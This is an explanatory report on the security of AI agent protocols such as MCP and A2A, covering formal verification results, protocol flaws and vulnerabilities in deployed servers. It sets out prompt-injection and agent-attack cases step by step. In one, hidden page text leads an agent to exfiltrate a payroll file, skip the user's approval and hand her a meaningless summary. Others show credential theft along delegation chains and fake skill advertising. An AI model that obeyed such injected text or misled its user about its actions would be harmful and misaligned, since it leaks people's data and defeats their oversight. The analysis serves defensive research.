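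These scores reflect expert judgement, not how often incidents occur. The researchers based them on the protocols' designs because too few public deployments existed to provide incident data. Small disagreements can change a risk's category. If the impact is 2, raising the likelihood from 2 to 3 moves the risk from medium to high. One of MCP's ratings also rests on the questionable claim that agents share their whole context with tools. A client normally sends a server only the arguments of a call.

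### Why reachability is not an attack rate

A counterexample shows that at least one sequence of steps leads to a bad state, but not how often that sequence occurs. The failure of four of the six invariants for A2A doesn't mean that an attacker has a 67% chance of success. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of how common the problems are.

An experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues shows how far the two can differ. They connected an MCP client to an honest payment server and a malicious one, each offering a tool with the same name. MCP doesn't cryptographically tie a tool's name to its provider, so the client needed its own way to choose. The researchers ran 100 trials under each condition:

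| How the client chose | Calls that went to the malicious server |
|---|---|
| First in the list, honest server listed first | 0% |
| First in the list, malicious server listed first | 100% |
| Best description, honest server's description more convincing | 0% |
| Best description, malicious server's description more convincing | 100% |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52% |

The underlying gap in MCP was the same throughout the experiment. A formal model that allowed either choice would show only that a call can reach the wrong server. The 52% is roughly the 50% expected from random choice, and the experiment's percentages reflect the client's selection rule more than the protocol.

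A bad state can still be reachable when the attack success rate is low. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't fully independent, since wording that fails once may keep failing, but an attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording.

A single trace can combine the two kinds of evidence. In the three-step attack on the payroll file, the assistant reads the invoice because the manager asked it to, so that step needs no estimate. Whether it then opens the payroll file and sends the contents depends on its language model, and tests can measure how often a particular model does so. If the company removes the assistant's permission to open that file, this trace becomes impossible and its rate no longer needs to be measured.

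## What harm can an agent do while obeying every rule of the protocol?

An agent that follows every rule of A2A can still read another client's conversation, collect credentials meant for someone else, and receive confidential documents for work it can't do. Lotfi and colleagues describe all three harms in their September 2026 analysis of A2A version 1.0.0. They assume that the adversary complies with the protocol and that every optional safeguard is switched on.

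The analysis confirmed eleven vulnerabilities, which the table groups by stage of an A2A interaction. The last column lists what each one endangers: confidentiality (data reaches someone who shouldn't have it), integrity (data or results become wrong) or availability (work stops).

| Stage | What A2A leaves open | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody has to verify the skills an agent advertises | Confidentiality, integrity |
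| Discovery | No firm rule on whose signing keys to trust | Confidentiality |
| Initiation | A client can enter another client's conversation | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Execution | Live updates can continue after a client loses its permission | Confidentiality |
| Execution | Artifacts sent in pieces lack an integrity check | Integrity |
| Execution | When requests overlap, a permission can change between its check and its use | Integrity, confidentiality |
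| Execution | Nobody has to verify the address that receives task notifications | Availability, confidentiality |
| Interruption | A login request in mid-task can widen an agent's access | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Interruption | The user's identity gets lost between agents | Confidentiality |
| Interruption | Agents can wait for each other in a circle | Availability |
| Interruption | A paused task never times out | Availability |

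Eight of the eleven threaten confidentiality. Four arise during interruption, the smallest of the six stages in the formal model. While a task is paused, a remote agent can ask for documents or logins that the client hadn't planned to give it.

These findings are about the text of a specification. Lotfi and colleagues leave reproducing each one in running software to future work, and a particular product may block any of them with its own checks.

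### Entering another client's conversation

A2A lets a client group related tasks into one conversation, identified by a context ID. The remote agent can carry information between tasks, including preferences, business data and earlier approvals. The server ties each task to the client that created it, but A2A has no rule about who owns the conversation.

Suppose that the timber supplier is also a customer of the invoice checker and has obtained the context ID of the furniture maker's conversation. The attack has four steps:

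1. The supplier logs in to the invoice checker under its own name.
2. It sends a message that contains the furniture maker's context ID but no task ID. A2A allows clients to start a new task in an existing conversation this way.
3. The invoice checker's software checks only that the context ID and the task ID are consistent. Without a task ID there is nothing to contradict, so the check passes.
4. The invoice checker's model answers the supplier's question with the furniture maker's history in front of it, which might include quotes from competing suppliers.

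The missing rule is that a client may use a conversation only if it owns the conversation or has the owner's permission. Besides causing the leak, its absence lets the supplier plant false claims, because the supplier's messages stay in the history. If the supplier wrote that the furniture maker had agreed to €62 a panel, the invoice checker might approve the next overpriced invoice. The supplier could add more messages as often as it liked.

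MCP's state handles raise a similar problem, since a poorly designed server can grant access to anyone who knows an identifier. In both cases the attacker first needs the identifier, and Lotfi and colleagues begin their scenario after the attacker has it. MCP's guidance includes an instruction for servers to check who owns the data behind a handle, but Lotfi and colleagues found no such instruction for A2A conversations.

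AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an agent infrastructure project, reads A2A's authorization section as requiring an authorization check on every operation, within the caller's boundaries. Lotfi and colleagues read it as covering only operations on tasks. This disagreement may matter less than it seems. The supplier would pass a check on tasks because it is starting its own task, which it is allowed to do. A broader check would stop it only if the developer had already decided that conversations have owners.

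MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, stores conversation memory in its A2A broker under the authenticated caller's identity and requires the same caller on every request. A supplier using another caller's context ID therefore shouldn't be able to reach the furniture maker's memory. The memory doesn't work unless the operator has set up a login policy that identifies the caller, which is a sensible default.

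### Losing the user's identity along a delegation chain

A2A establishes identity separately on each connection, and the messages don't carry it. This was already the design in version 0.2.1 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. It works for one client and one remote agent, but in a delegation chain each agent can identify only its immediate caller.

Now suppose that the company behind the invoice checker is dishonest, and that its agent passes tax lookups to an honest third agent, the register agent:

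1. The manager asks the assistant to check an invoice. The assistant delegates the task to the invoice checker with its own credentials, so the manager's identity goes no further.
2. The invoice checker delegates the lookup to the register agent.
3. The register agent needs access to an outside service, such as the furniture maker's online tax account. It pauses the task and reports that it requires authorization.
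4. The invoice checker relays this request to the assistant, which relays it to the manager. The request doesn't identify the agent that needs the login or the number of agents in between.
5. To the manager, the request seems to come from her own assistant. She obtains a credential from the tax service, which can't tell which agent will use it either.
6. The credential goes back down the chain through the invoice checker, which keeps a copy.

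The protocol doesn't require an authorization request to carry a verifiable record of who started the task and which agent is asking. Without that record, neither the manager nor the tax service can make an informed decision, and the manager can't even tell a real request from one the invoice checker invented. The invoice checker can also reuse the stolen credential for purposes the manager never approved, and collect more credentials from later tasks.

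The last step depends on where the credential goes. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, official guidance from an earlier version, allows the client either to give the new credential to the remote agent or to use it with the outside service directly. The direct option keeps the credential away from the invoice checker, but it still doesn't show the manager who wanted it.

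It is debatable whether an agent that steals credentials is compliant, since A2A requires that credentials obtained in this way be protected. Lotfi and colleagues reply that nobody can enforce this requirement across several hops, because the protocol never identifies the agent that the credential is for. That seems right, but it shows only that A2A fails to detect the theft, not that A2A permits it.

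### Advertising skills that an agent doesn't have

Each skill on an Agent Card has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, all written by the agent's operator. Suppose the manager asks her assistant to have last year's payroll audited, and the assistant has to find an agent for the job:

1. A fraudster sets up an agent and publishes a signed card that lists payroll auditing among its skills.
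2. The assistant finds the card, verifies the signature and chooses the agent because of its description.
3. The assistant logs in, delegates the audit and attaches the payroll file.
4. The fraudster's agent accepts the task, copies the file for its operator and returns an invented report that finds no errors.
5. The task ends as completed. Another agent may then rely on the report, for instance to prepare a tax return.

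This attack on the payroll file doesn't need prompt injection. The manager meant to send the file to an outside agent, and the only mistake was the choice of agent. A2A has no mechanism for verifying, certifying or testing an advertised skill. The harms are the loss of the data and a false result that can spread to other agents without causing a protocol error.

The fraudster's tactic is the A2A version of preference manipulation in MCP, where an attacker advertises a tool to get it chosen. The attacker can gain more in A2A, because a client often sends a remote agent whole documents, while a tool usually gets a few arguments. Lotfi and colleagues suggest letting third parties vouch for agents' skills, but they accept that this wouldn't establish how an agent behaves once it is running.

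### The A2A project's response

Lotfi and colleagues reported the conversation and identity flaws, which they consider the two most severe, to the A2A maintainers and proposed fixes. A2A's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with them to address both flaws in the specification. The researchers don't report any resulting change, and whether one has followed is unconfirmed. The published analysis covers only version 1.0.0, but according to AGNTCY, version 1.0.1 appeared in May 2026.

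### Broken rules and missing rules

AgentThread, which Zheng and colleagues described in June 2026, also tested whether software follows the rules that do exist. The table divides its 55 checks, of which 35 failed, by protocol:

| Protocol | Failed | Passed | Not applicable or not checked | Failures confirmed in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ANP | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
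| Agent Communication Protocol | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The zeros for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol are doubtful because the paper's evidence on them conflicts. Three of the 35 failures involve connections between protocols.

Nine of the twelve confirmed failures came from three problems that MCP, A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol all shared. The software didn't enforce the user's consent, didn't keep a complete audit record and didn't revoke credentials at the right time. The other three failures were unlimited delegation in A2A, unsanitized tool outputs in MCP, and MCP tool definitions with no cryptographic link to their provider.

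Only one of the nine failures in MCP and A2A breaks a stated requirement, MCP's rule that servers must sanitize tool outputs. MCP recommends but does not require consent, audit logs and expiring credentials, so software can omit them and still conform. The other five failures, including all four in A2A, involve controls that the specifications never required. An A2A agent can therefore comply with the protocol while delegating without limit, skipping consent, keeping no records and never revoking a credential.

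A weak specification doesn't always produce weak software. MCP's specification also failed a check for falling back to a safe state after an error, but the failure didn't reproduce in the official SDK because the HTTP layer compensated for it.

Zheng and colleagues consider the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, the source of their most severe single-protocol result. The protocol doesn't restrict where an agent may write files or require it to ask for permission. A compliant agent can therefore change sensitive files outside its project. Hostile text that it reads in a code repository could lead it to make a change that lasts beyond the session.

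ANP has the strongest built-in security of the five protocols, with decentralised identities, end-to-end encryption and rules for expiring tokens. It passed the identity check but failed the checks on consent, audit and revoking credentials, so a protocol can have strong identity and encryption and still lack the other controls.

### What can "sanitize" mean for natural language?

Sanitizing user input has a fairly exact meaning for a database query, because the query's fixed grammar lets software mark the input as data. English has no equivalent marking that is guaranteed to stop a language model from treating data as instructions.

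A developer could interpret MCP's rule narrowly and remove only invisible characters, scripts and other material whose removal a reader wouldn't notice. A tester could check that easily. But the supplier's notice about the payroll file would remain because it is written in ordinary words. Plain language was the most reliable form of attack in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

A broader interpretation would remove anything that looks like an instruction, including the many instructions in honest documents. The supplier's invoice may include a request that customers quote the order number when they pay, and the manager needs to know that. This interpretation could also miss the dangerous notice if it were worded as a statement that nobody can validate the invoice without the payroll file.

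A server could also return only fixed fields, such as a numeric price, which would leave no room for a written instruction. That works for a price lookup but not for the web reader, whose purpose is to return pages its developer has never seen.

The rule also relies on a party that may be the attacker. A malicious web reader won't remove its own attack, so the rule helps only when an honest server passes on an outsider's text. According to Zheng and Zhang, MCP also says clients should validate tool results before passing them to the model. The client is a better place for this check because it acts on the user's behalf, but the check is only recommended, not required.

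Every injected text got through in AgentThread's tests, which is good evidence that the official software makes no attempt to sanitize text. But the tests can't establish what would count as compliance. Those of MCP's reference servers used 11 patterns: five in web pages, three in a database and three in a version-control tool. A server that removed only those 11 would pass but could still let a reworded attack through. For tools that return free text, the one requirement that is clearly breached may be impossible for any developer to fully meet.

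### Do the two analyses disagree about Agent Cards?

AgentThread passes A2A on "capability attestation", while Lotfi and colleagues call A2A's skill claims "unattested". These findings mostly don't conflict, because they use attestation in different senses. Zheng and colleagues don't define the check in detail, but AgentRFC, the earlier paper by two of them, defines capability attestation as a cryptographic link between a list of capabilities and the agent that declares it, which lets others reject a forged list. The link shows who published a claim, but Lotfi and colleagues ask whether the claim is true, which a signature can't establish. The fraudster's payroll agent would pass the check AgentRFC describes even though its claims are false.

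The pass is still generous, since Zheng and Zhang had earlier found no protocol with this link. The later paper may credit A2A for its optional card signatures, but it doesn't explain the change.

The versions also differ. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification of A2A 1.0.0, while AgentThread's A2A tests used version 0.3.25 of the software kit. This probably doesn't explain the conflict, because both versions supported card signing. *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, published by the security vendor Semgrep, says A2A has supported it since version 0.3. Neither version provides a way to verify that an advertised skill is real.

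### Are these the protocol's job?

The A2A project deliberately leaves many of these controls to developers. Its enterprise guidance describes authorization logic as "specific to the agent's implementation", the data the agent handles and the company's policies. There is a good case for this, since an invoice checker and a medical-records agent need different rules about who may see what. Some companies may also want several clients to share a conversation, such as an accounts department and its outside accountant. Websites that use HTTP likewise decide for themselves who may open each page.

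Lotfi and colleagues argue that treating conversation ownership, delegation records, skill attestation and credential limits as implementation concerns, as the A2A project does, leaves exploitable gaps in systems that comply fully. But their method partly assumes this conclusion, because A2ABreak could count a control as missing even when the specification vaguely left it to implementers. Someone who agrees with the A2A project that implementers are responsible for these controls would probably reject several of the eleven vulnerabilities.

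The argument for leaving controls to developers is strongest for conversation ownership, because a server can enforce it alone, as MuleSoft's broker does. However, a rule in the protocol would also protect the customers of less careful vendors.

It is much weaker for identity. If the assistant attached the manager's identity to a task and the invoice checker dropped it, the register agent would receive nothing. Every agent in the chain has to use the same format, and agreeing on formats is what protocols are for. (An individual draft at the IETF proposes one based on OAuth.)

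Neither the protocol nor the furniture maker can solve the problem of false skill claims alone. A protocol can provide a standard place for third-party endorsements, but the furniture maker would still have to decide whose endorsements to accept.

Developers also need tools to implement the controls they are responsible for. Zheng and colleagues examined who was responsible for each control in four of the protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification made someone responsible for the control but the software kit had no mechanism for it, so a developer would have to notice the omission and build the control from scratch. Apart from basic checks on message formats and sessions, ANP's identity check was the only security control they found with both a clear owner and working enforcement.

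## Why can components that are safe alone become unsafe together?

The furniture maker's web reader can send requests to the internet, and the manager's file reader can open her files. Neither tool can do both, but an assistant connected to both tools can read a file and send it to a stranger. Such a breach is a composition failure, because it appears only when someone connects components that are acceptable separately.

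### A file read through one server and sent out through another

The security company Snyk demonstrated a breach of this kind in July 2025. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes an agent built on LibreChat, an open-source chat platform, with the model gpt-4o-mini and two MCP servers. Anthropic's official Fetch server retrieved web pages. A community server, markdownify-mcp, converted web pages and local files into Markdown, a simple text format. The user asked the agent to fetch a page that the attacker controlled, and the page contained a hidden paragraph of instructions. The agent then made two more calls:

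| Call | Server | What that server received |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the page | Fetch | A request for a web page, as the user wanted |
| 2. Convert a local file | markdownify-mcp | A request for a file, from its usual client |
| 3. Fetch another address, with the file's contents in it | Fetch | A request for another web page |

Each call named a real tool and supplied arguments of the right type. Calls 1 and 3 used the same tool. The breach lies in the sequence, because text from call 1 led to call 2, and call 3 sent the result of call 2 to the attacker. The hidden paragraph also told the model not to ask for approval and to give the user a meaningless summary.

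In an early warning about MCP, the programmer Simon Willison said it is dangerous to combine private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. A file reader supplies the private data, and a web reader supplies the other two.

Snyk's example is weaker evidence that safe components can become unsafe together than this account suggests, because markdownify-mcp wasn't safe alone. Its file tool accepted any path on the computer, and its page tool fetched any address, including those of internal services. Because the server could both fetch pages and read files, it had all three ingredients itself, and an attacker might not have needed the Fetch server. Snyk supplied fixes on 7 May 2025, and the project merged them. Snyk gives no success rate, and gpt-4o-mini is now an old model.

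The furniture maker's servers are a better test of the idea because each has only part of what the attack needs. Fixing the file reader wouldn't help her either. A path check can keep it out of system folders, but the payroll file is in a folder the manager wants it to open.

### The missing rule and who could enforce it

Zheng and colleagues use Snyk's case as the running example for AgentThread, their formal framework. They say the missing rule is roughly that text fetched from the network must not authorize a later file read and outbound transfer.

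The word "authorize" is hard to apply because a program can easily record the order of the calls, but can't easily determine why the model made them. In the honest invoice check, the assistant also reads a web page, then opens a file (the purchase order) and sends it to another company. The calls come in the same order as in the attack, but the manager's task needs the purchase order, while only the attacker wants the payroll file.

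Four parties could try to enforce the rule:

- *The web reader* receives only requests for pages. It might notice file contents in an address, but it has no access to the file and can't compare the two.
- *The file reader* can restrict which folders it opens. It doesn't know what the model read beforehand or where the contents will go.
- *The user* can refuse a call. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show her a tool's inputs before calling the server, specifically to prevent leaks. At the third call, the manager could then find payroll data inside a long web address, if she read it carefully. But she would have approved the calls one at a time, and the first two would have looked reasonable.
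- *The host* handles all three calls and holds the whole conversation, so it alone has enough information to judge the sequence.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps each server from seeing the conversation or the other servers. This protects the user's privacy but also prevents a server from checking the sequence of calls, so that job falls to the host. MCP's July 2026 architecture has the host control interactions between servers and enforce "security boundaries". But it doesn't specify which data flows the host has to stop, so a developer could follow the specification while letting text from any server lead to a call on any other.

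A host could fill this gap with its own policy. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, a vendor's guide, recommends blocking sequences that go from untrusted text to sensitive data to a public destination. Information-flow control is one way to do this. But when the assistant delegates work to the invoice checker, A2A hides the invoice checker's tool calls from the assistant, so no single component can observe the full sequence.

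### Formal models of eight protocol pairs

Zheng and colleagues studied such connections more generally by joining their formal models in pairs. Each combined model contains the steps of both protocols and a bridge, the software that carries text, credentials or permissions from one protocol to the other. In the furniture maker's system, the assistant's host is the bridge.

The contract is a finite list of what the bridge may do. The bridge can put a tool's result into an agent's context only if the contract includes that right, and it can read a file and send it out only with both file and network rights. A counterexample therefore shows which right made the breach possible, so a developer can remove that right.

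The researchers checked 43 security obligations, which are of two kinds. The 31 *boundary-risk obligations* ask whether connecting the protocols opens a path for an attack, such as from a tool's text to another agent's authority. The 12 *bridge-contract obligations* check that the bridge itself behaves properly. For example, it must not invent a login, alter the record of what an agent was originally allowed to do, or hide a delegation. The model checker found counterexamples to 30 of the 43:

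| Protocols joined | Obligations | With counterexamples | Example of a failure | Software evidence for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge widens an agent's authority | None |
| MCP and MCP, chained | 7 | 5 | Injected text passes along the chain | Yes |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | An action avoids the consent step | None |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The two sides treat authority differently | None |
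| A2A and A2A, federated | 4 | 2 | Delegated authority grows between groups | None |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Injected text leads to a local action | Yes |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender supplies unsafe content | None |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delegates too much | None |
| Total | 43 | 30 | | |

Some of these failures come from hidden intermediaries. In a chained deployment, the client connects to one MCP server, which passes its calls to a second. The client then relies on the second server without any way to check it. (This differs slightly from Snyk's case, where the host connected to both servers directly.)

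Other failures arise because the protocols have different rules for consent or authority. If one protocol requires consent before a sensitive action and the other doesn't, the bridge can send the action through the second. Zheng and Zhang call this a confused deputy. The two ANP pairs fail for a different reason, which is that verifying an agent's identity through ANP doesn't make the agent's text safe or limit what it can delegate.

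Zheng and colleagues modelled only pairs of protocols, because adding a third would greatly enlarge the search and make it harder to tell which connection caused a failure. The furniture maker's system joins two MCP servers to an A2A agent, so no single model in the table covers all of it.

### Why 30 of 43 isn't a probability of attack

The 43 obligations are questions the researchers chose, not attempted attacks, and each counts once, whether the harm is a leaked payroll file or a missing log entry. A counterexample shows only that the bad state is reachable, not how often a real agent would reach it.

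The failure rate depends heavily on what the researchers count. An earlier version of Zheng and Zhang's work, from March 2026, had five composed models and 21 obligations, of which 20 (95%) failed. The rate in the later study was 70% because it had more protocol pairs and a different set of obligations, including checks on the bridge's own behaviour, not because agent protocols had become safer.

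If all 12 of those bridge checks passed, which is consistent with the published totals, then 30 of the 31 boundary risks failed, or 97%. Zheng and colleagues also ran 40 checks of whether the composed models were well formed, and all passed. They sensibly leave these out of the security total, since including them would lower the failure rate to 30 of 83, or 36%, without making any deployment safer.

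### How a tool's text can widen another agent's authority

The researchers' main example joins MCP to A2A. Text from an MCP tool enters an orchestrator that coordinates A2A agents, and one of those agents ends up with more authority than it was originally given. Let G(x) be the set of permissions originally granted to agent x for the task, and H(x) the set it holds now. If outside text has compromised the bridge, the following must still be true for every agent on the A2A side:

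H(x) ⊆ G(x)

Adapted to the furniture maker, the counterexample goes as follows:

1. The task needs only invoices, so the assistant gives the invoice checker permission to read them. G and H for the invoice checker are both {invoices}.
2. The web reader returns the supplier's price page. It includes a notice that the invoice checker needs payroll access to validate the invoice.
3. The host puts this text into the context from which the assistant's model writes A2A tasks. The bridge is now compromised.
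4. The assistant gives the invoice checker the payroll permission as well. H is now {invoices, payroll}, while G is still {invoices}, so the rule is broken.
5. The MCP side may have a record of a page being fetched, and the A2A side a record of a delegation. Neither side has a complete record linking the two.

The rule from the earlier delegation example, that an agent may delegate only authority it holds, wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant does hold the payroll permission. But the manager's task gives it no reason to share that permission.

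Zheng and colleagues argue that the failure can't be found by analysing either protocol alone. That is true of the complete path, but two flaws could be found separately, since the MCP software didn't sanitize the tool's output and A2A had no limit on delegation. If A2A refused any delegation beyond the original grant, step 4 would fail whatever the price page contained. The example is therefore stronger evidence that weak protocols can worsen each other's flaws than that sound protocols can become unsafe together. The missing audit link is more clearly a problem of composition, because each side could keep a perfect record of its own operations and still not record how they connect to the other's.

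### Which failures ran in real software?

The widening of authority from MCP to A2A has been shown only in a formal model. AgentThread's software tests reproduced each half of the path separately, but not the complete path through a bridge.

Only two of the eight pairs have evidence from software. Four tests of chained MCP servers produced four findings. Code inspection produced four more for MCP joined to the Agent Client Protocol, and a further test ran the software and confirmed the injection. If each of the eight findings matches a different counterexample, the other 22 counterexamples exist only in the models.

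It is a little unclear whether the tests of the chained servers included observed behaviour. The paper's results summary marks them as including it, but its evaluation overview lists only one behavioural test of a composed system, the one with the Agent Client Protocol.

The researchers also wrote the test bridge themselves, and their test program ran it in one process with both protocols. A commercial host might add protections that their bridge lacked, or introduce new flaws. Snyk's demonstration used an existing chat platform and a real model, so it is better evidence that a leak across two servers can happen in practice, though it is a single case.

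### When a call goes to the wrong server

Connecting a second server can also cause harm without any injected instruction. In a payment experiment that Anbiaee and colleagues published in February 2026, a malicious server offered a tool with the same name as an honest server's. The malicious server received anywhere from none to all of the calls, depending on how the client chose between the two. The user had asked for a bank-approved provider, and the malicious server returned a convincing approval, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

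The attacker could add a server where the client would find it, or add a tool to a previously legitimate server, but couldn't break into the host, defeat encryption or intercept traffic.

When the client used the first server in its list that offered the tool, the order of the list determined which server received each call. This was also true when the client read its servers from a registry folder, where the file names set the order. An attacker might therefore divert calls to their own server just by choosing a file name that sorts earlier.

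Six of the experiment's seven conditions used a fixed rule, so repeating each of those 100 times added little to a single trial. The experiment shows that a new server can redirect a call meant for another server that hasn't changed, but the researchers arranged the collisions themselves.

Tool names collide even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports collisions among 775 tools in a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, with the name "search" appearing on 32 servers. A collision matters only when one client connects to two servers that share a tool name, but then a confidential search could go to the wrong company even if both companies are honest.

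Many clients no longer choose between tools with the same name in the ways that Anbiaee and colleagues tested. According to Microsoft, the OpenAI Agents SDK reports an error when two tools share a name, and Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar change to Codex CLI and notes that Cursor also adds prefixes. Spring AI's *Interface McpToolNamePrefixGenerator* documents the same technique for that framework.

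A prefix ensures that a call goes to the server the model selected, but the model can still select the wrong one. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients distinguish tools with the same name, for instance with a server identifier, but does not require a particular method. It advises against relying on the name a server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same one. Microsoft suggests generating prefixes from server names, which is safe if the names come from the user's own configuration but much less safe if a malicious server can choose its own.

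### Controls without an owner

AgentThread also keeps responsibility records, which track who is supposed to provide each security control. Each record links the control to the relevant text in the specification and lists the requirement's strength, the party it names, what the official software does and the type of any gap. Zheng and colleagues compiled 35 records: 14 for MCP, nine for A2A, seven for the Agent Client Protocol and five for ANP.

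They record that, in Snyk's case, the specification doesn't state the missing rule and the software doesn't enforce it. They classify the rule as a "composition orphan", meaning that the need for it arises when components are connected and no specification makes anyone responsible for it. In the more common kind of gap, a specification names a responsible party but the software gives that party no mechanism.

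In every composition they examined, the researchers found a part for which no protocol assigns responsibility. These parts include the bridge between chained MCP servers, the orchestrator of A2A agents, and MCP tools used inside an Agent Client Protocol agent.

The MCP specification states that the host enforces security boundaries, which seems to contradict this finding. Zheng and colleagues are right that no specification assigns this particular rule, but "no owner" is too strong if it means that nobody could be held responsible. Given MCP's description, the manager has good reason to expect the assistant's developer to control what passes between servers. Responsibility is harder to assign with A2A, because the invoice checker's company runs a part of the system that the furniture maker can't inspect.

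This uncertainty makes flaws hard to report. Someone who finds an ordinary bug can report it to the developer of the faulty program. In the two-server attack, the web reader's vendor can correctly reply that its server fetched the requested page, and the file reader's developer can correctly reply that its server opened the requested file. Zheng and colleagues point to a dispute over how MCP connects local servers, in which those responsible for the protocol treated the reported behaviour as intended, but products built on the protocol still needed protection.

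### Which results still apply after July 2026?

AgentThread tested version 1.26.0 of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) software kit, and Anbiaee and colleagues tested version 1.25.0. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 then removed sessions and the handshake that opened them. The MCP project announced updated official kits with that revision, but neither study tested them.

Results that depend on sessions need to be reanalyzed. AgentThread's finding that a credential can outlive its MCP session has no direct equivalent in a protocol without sessions. The composed model of MCP and A2A also tracks MCP sessions, and some of its nine obligations concern how ending a session on one side affects the other. Someone would have to rebuild that model before its count of seven counterexamples could apply to the current protocol.

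The current specification still requires servers to sanitize tool outputs and only advises clients to validate results, ask for confirmation and keep logs. None of these rules defines what text from one server may cause the agent to do with another. An assistant that follows the specification could therefore repeat Snyk's three calls. Updated software might block those calls, but the protocol doesn't require it to.

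Removing sessions may also have given one server a new way to reach another. State handles now sit in the shared context, so text from one server could lead the model to send that server a handle that belongs to another. If the second server doesn't check who owns the handle, a malicious web reader could use it to reach the manager's data on a server it was never connected to.

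## What has been shown in deployed systems?

Attackers have harmed people through deployed MCP servers, but few such cases are public. The two clearest didn't depend on misleading a model. Most evidence about deployed systems comes from researchers who scanned, inspected or tested them. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
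|---|---|---|
| Exposure count | Many servers answer requests from the internet | Whether anyone could abuse them |
| Flaw confirmed by the vendor | A particular product had a particular weakness | Whether anyone exploited it |
| Demonstration on a live product | The attack works outside a laboratory | How often it would work, and whether criminals use it |
| Harm by a real attacker | Someone carried out the attack and there were victims | How many similar cases nobody has reported |

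### Counting exposed servers

Censys, a company that scans the public internet, counted 12,520 exposed MCP services in April 2026. The count doesn't show how many are vulnerable, because some may require a login before running a tool, hold only public data, or be abandoned tests. Semantic attacks also need an agent to target, and the count doesn't show whether any agent uses a given server.

A scan misses other servers, such as the file reader on the manager's computer. A supplier's invoice can still lead the assistant to open files with that reader.

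The blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) reports that BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 exposed MCP servers in early 2026 and found server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws in 36.7% of them, or roughly 2,600. SSRF lets an attacker make a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. The post is anonymous and second-hand, so the percentage needs some caution. It also doesn't measure how many of those servers can reach anything valuable.

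The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance on MCP is a sign of official concern about the protocol, but it isn't a record of attacks.

### The flaw behind "protocol pivoting"

Suppose the web reader runs inside its vendor's network, alongside a billing database that accepts requests only from machines on that network. Wording in the timber supplier's invoice leads the assistant to ask the web reader to fetch the database's address. The web reader handles this like any other page request and returns the billing records to the assistant.

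To prevent this, the web reader has to check where an address leads at the moment it connects. An earlier check isn't enough, because a permitted website can redirect the request to an internal machine. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a domain name can also point to a public machine during the check and to an internal one immediately afterwards.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported this type of flaw to several organisations. Five of them have fixed it, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* also names the security company Rapid7.

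| Organisation | What was wrong | Status | Main source for the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A database toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led | Fixed | Google's own description |
| JPMorgan Chase | One tool on a documentation server fetched any address it received | Fixed | Mohiuddin |
| Weaviate, a database company | A module for Google services could be pointed at other hosts | Fixed | Mohiuddin |
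| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | A server for open data fetched addresses that others supplied | Fixed | Mohiuddin |
| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | Fixed | Mohiuddin |
| Rapid7 | A flaw in one tool | Fixed in September 2026 | News report |
| US federal government | Findings on five servers, one of them for veterans' claims | Open in October 2026 | Mohiuddin |

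Google's case is the best documented. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), carries Google's description of the flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases. An attacker or a malicious prompt could supply a path that made the toolbox send requests to internal machines. Google's fix guards against DNS rebinding and lets operators list permitted and blocked addresses. Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin.

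Google rated the severity of its flaw 8.0 out of 10 ("high") under version 4 of the standard scoring system. Under version 3, the same flaw scores 6.1 ("medium"), according to exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a copy of the database entry. Rapid7's flaw scored 2.7. None of these numbers is a probability of attack, and Google's rating records no known exploit code and no known attempts. It also records no impact on other systems, which is a little odd, since SSRF is dangerous because it can reach other systems.

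In May 2026, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and he regards the fixes as confirmation. The JPMorgan case supports him in one respect. Its developers didn't inherit the flaw, because the Amazon project they adapted never fetched the caller's address. But a researcher who looks for one flaw and publishes his successes can't show how common it is unless he also reports how many servers he tested and found safe.

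Other vendors have confirmed similar flaws. IBM disclosed that its ContextForge MCP Gateway checked a tool's address only when a user registered the tool. A low-privilege user could register a harmless address and later point its domain name at an internal machine. This resembles a rug pull because the harmful change comes after the approval check.

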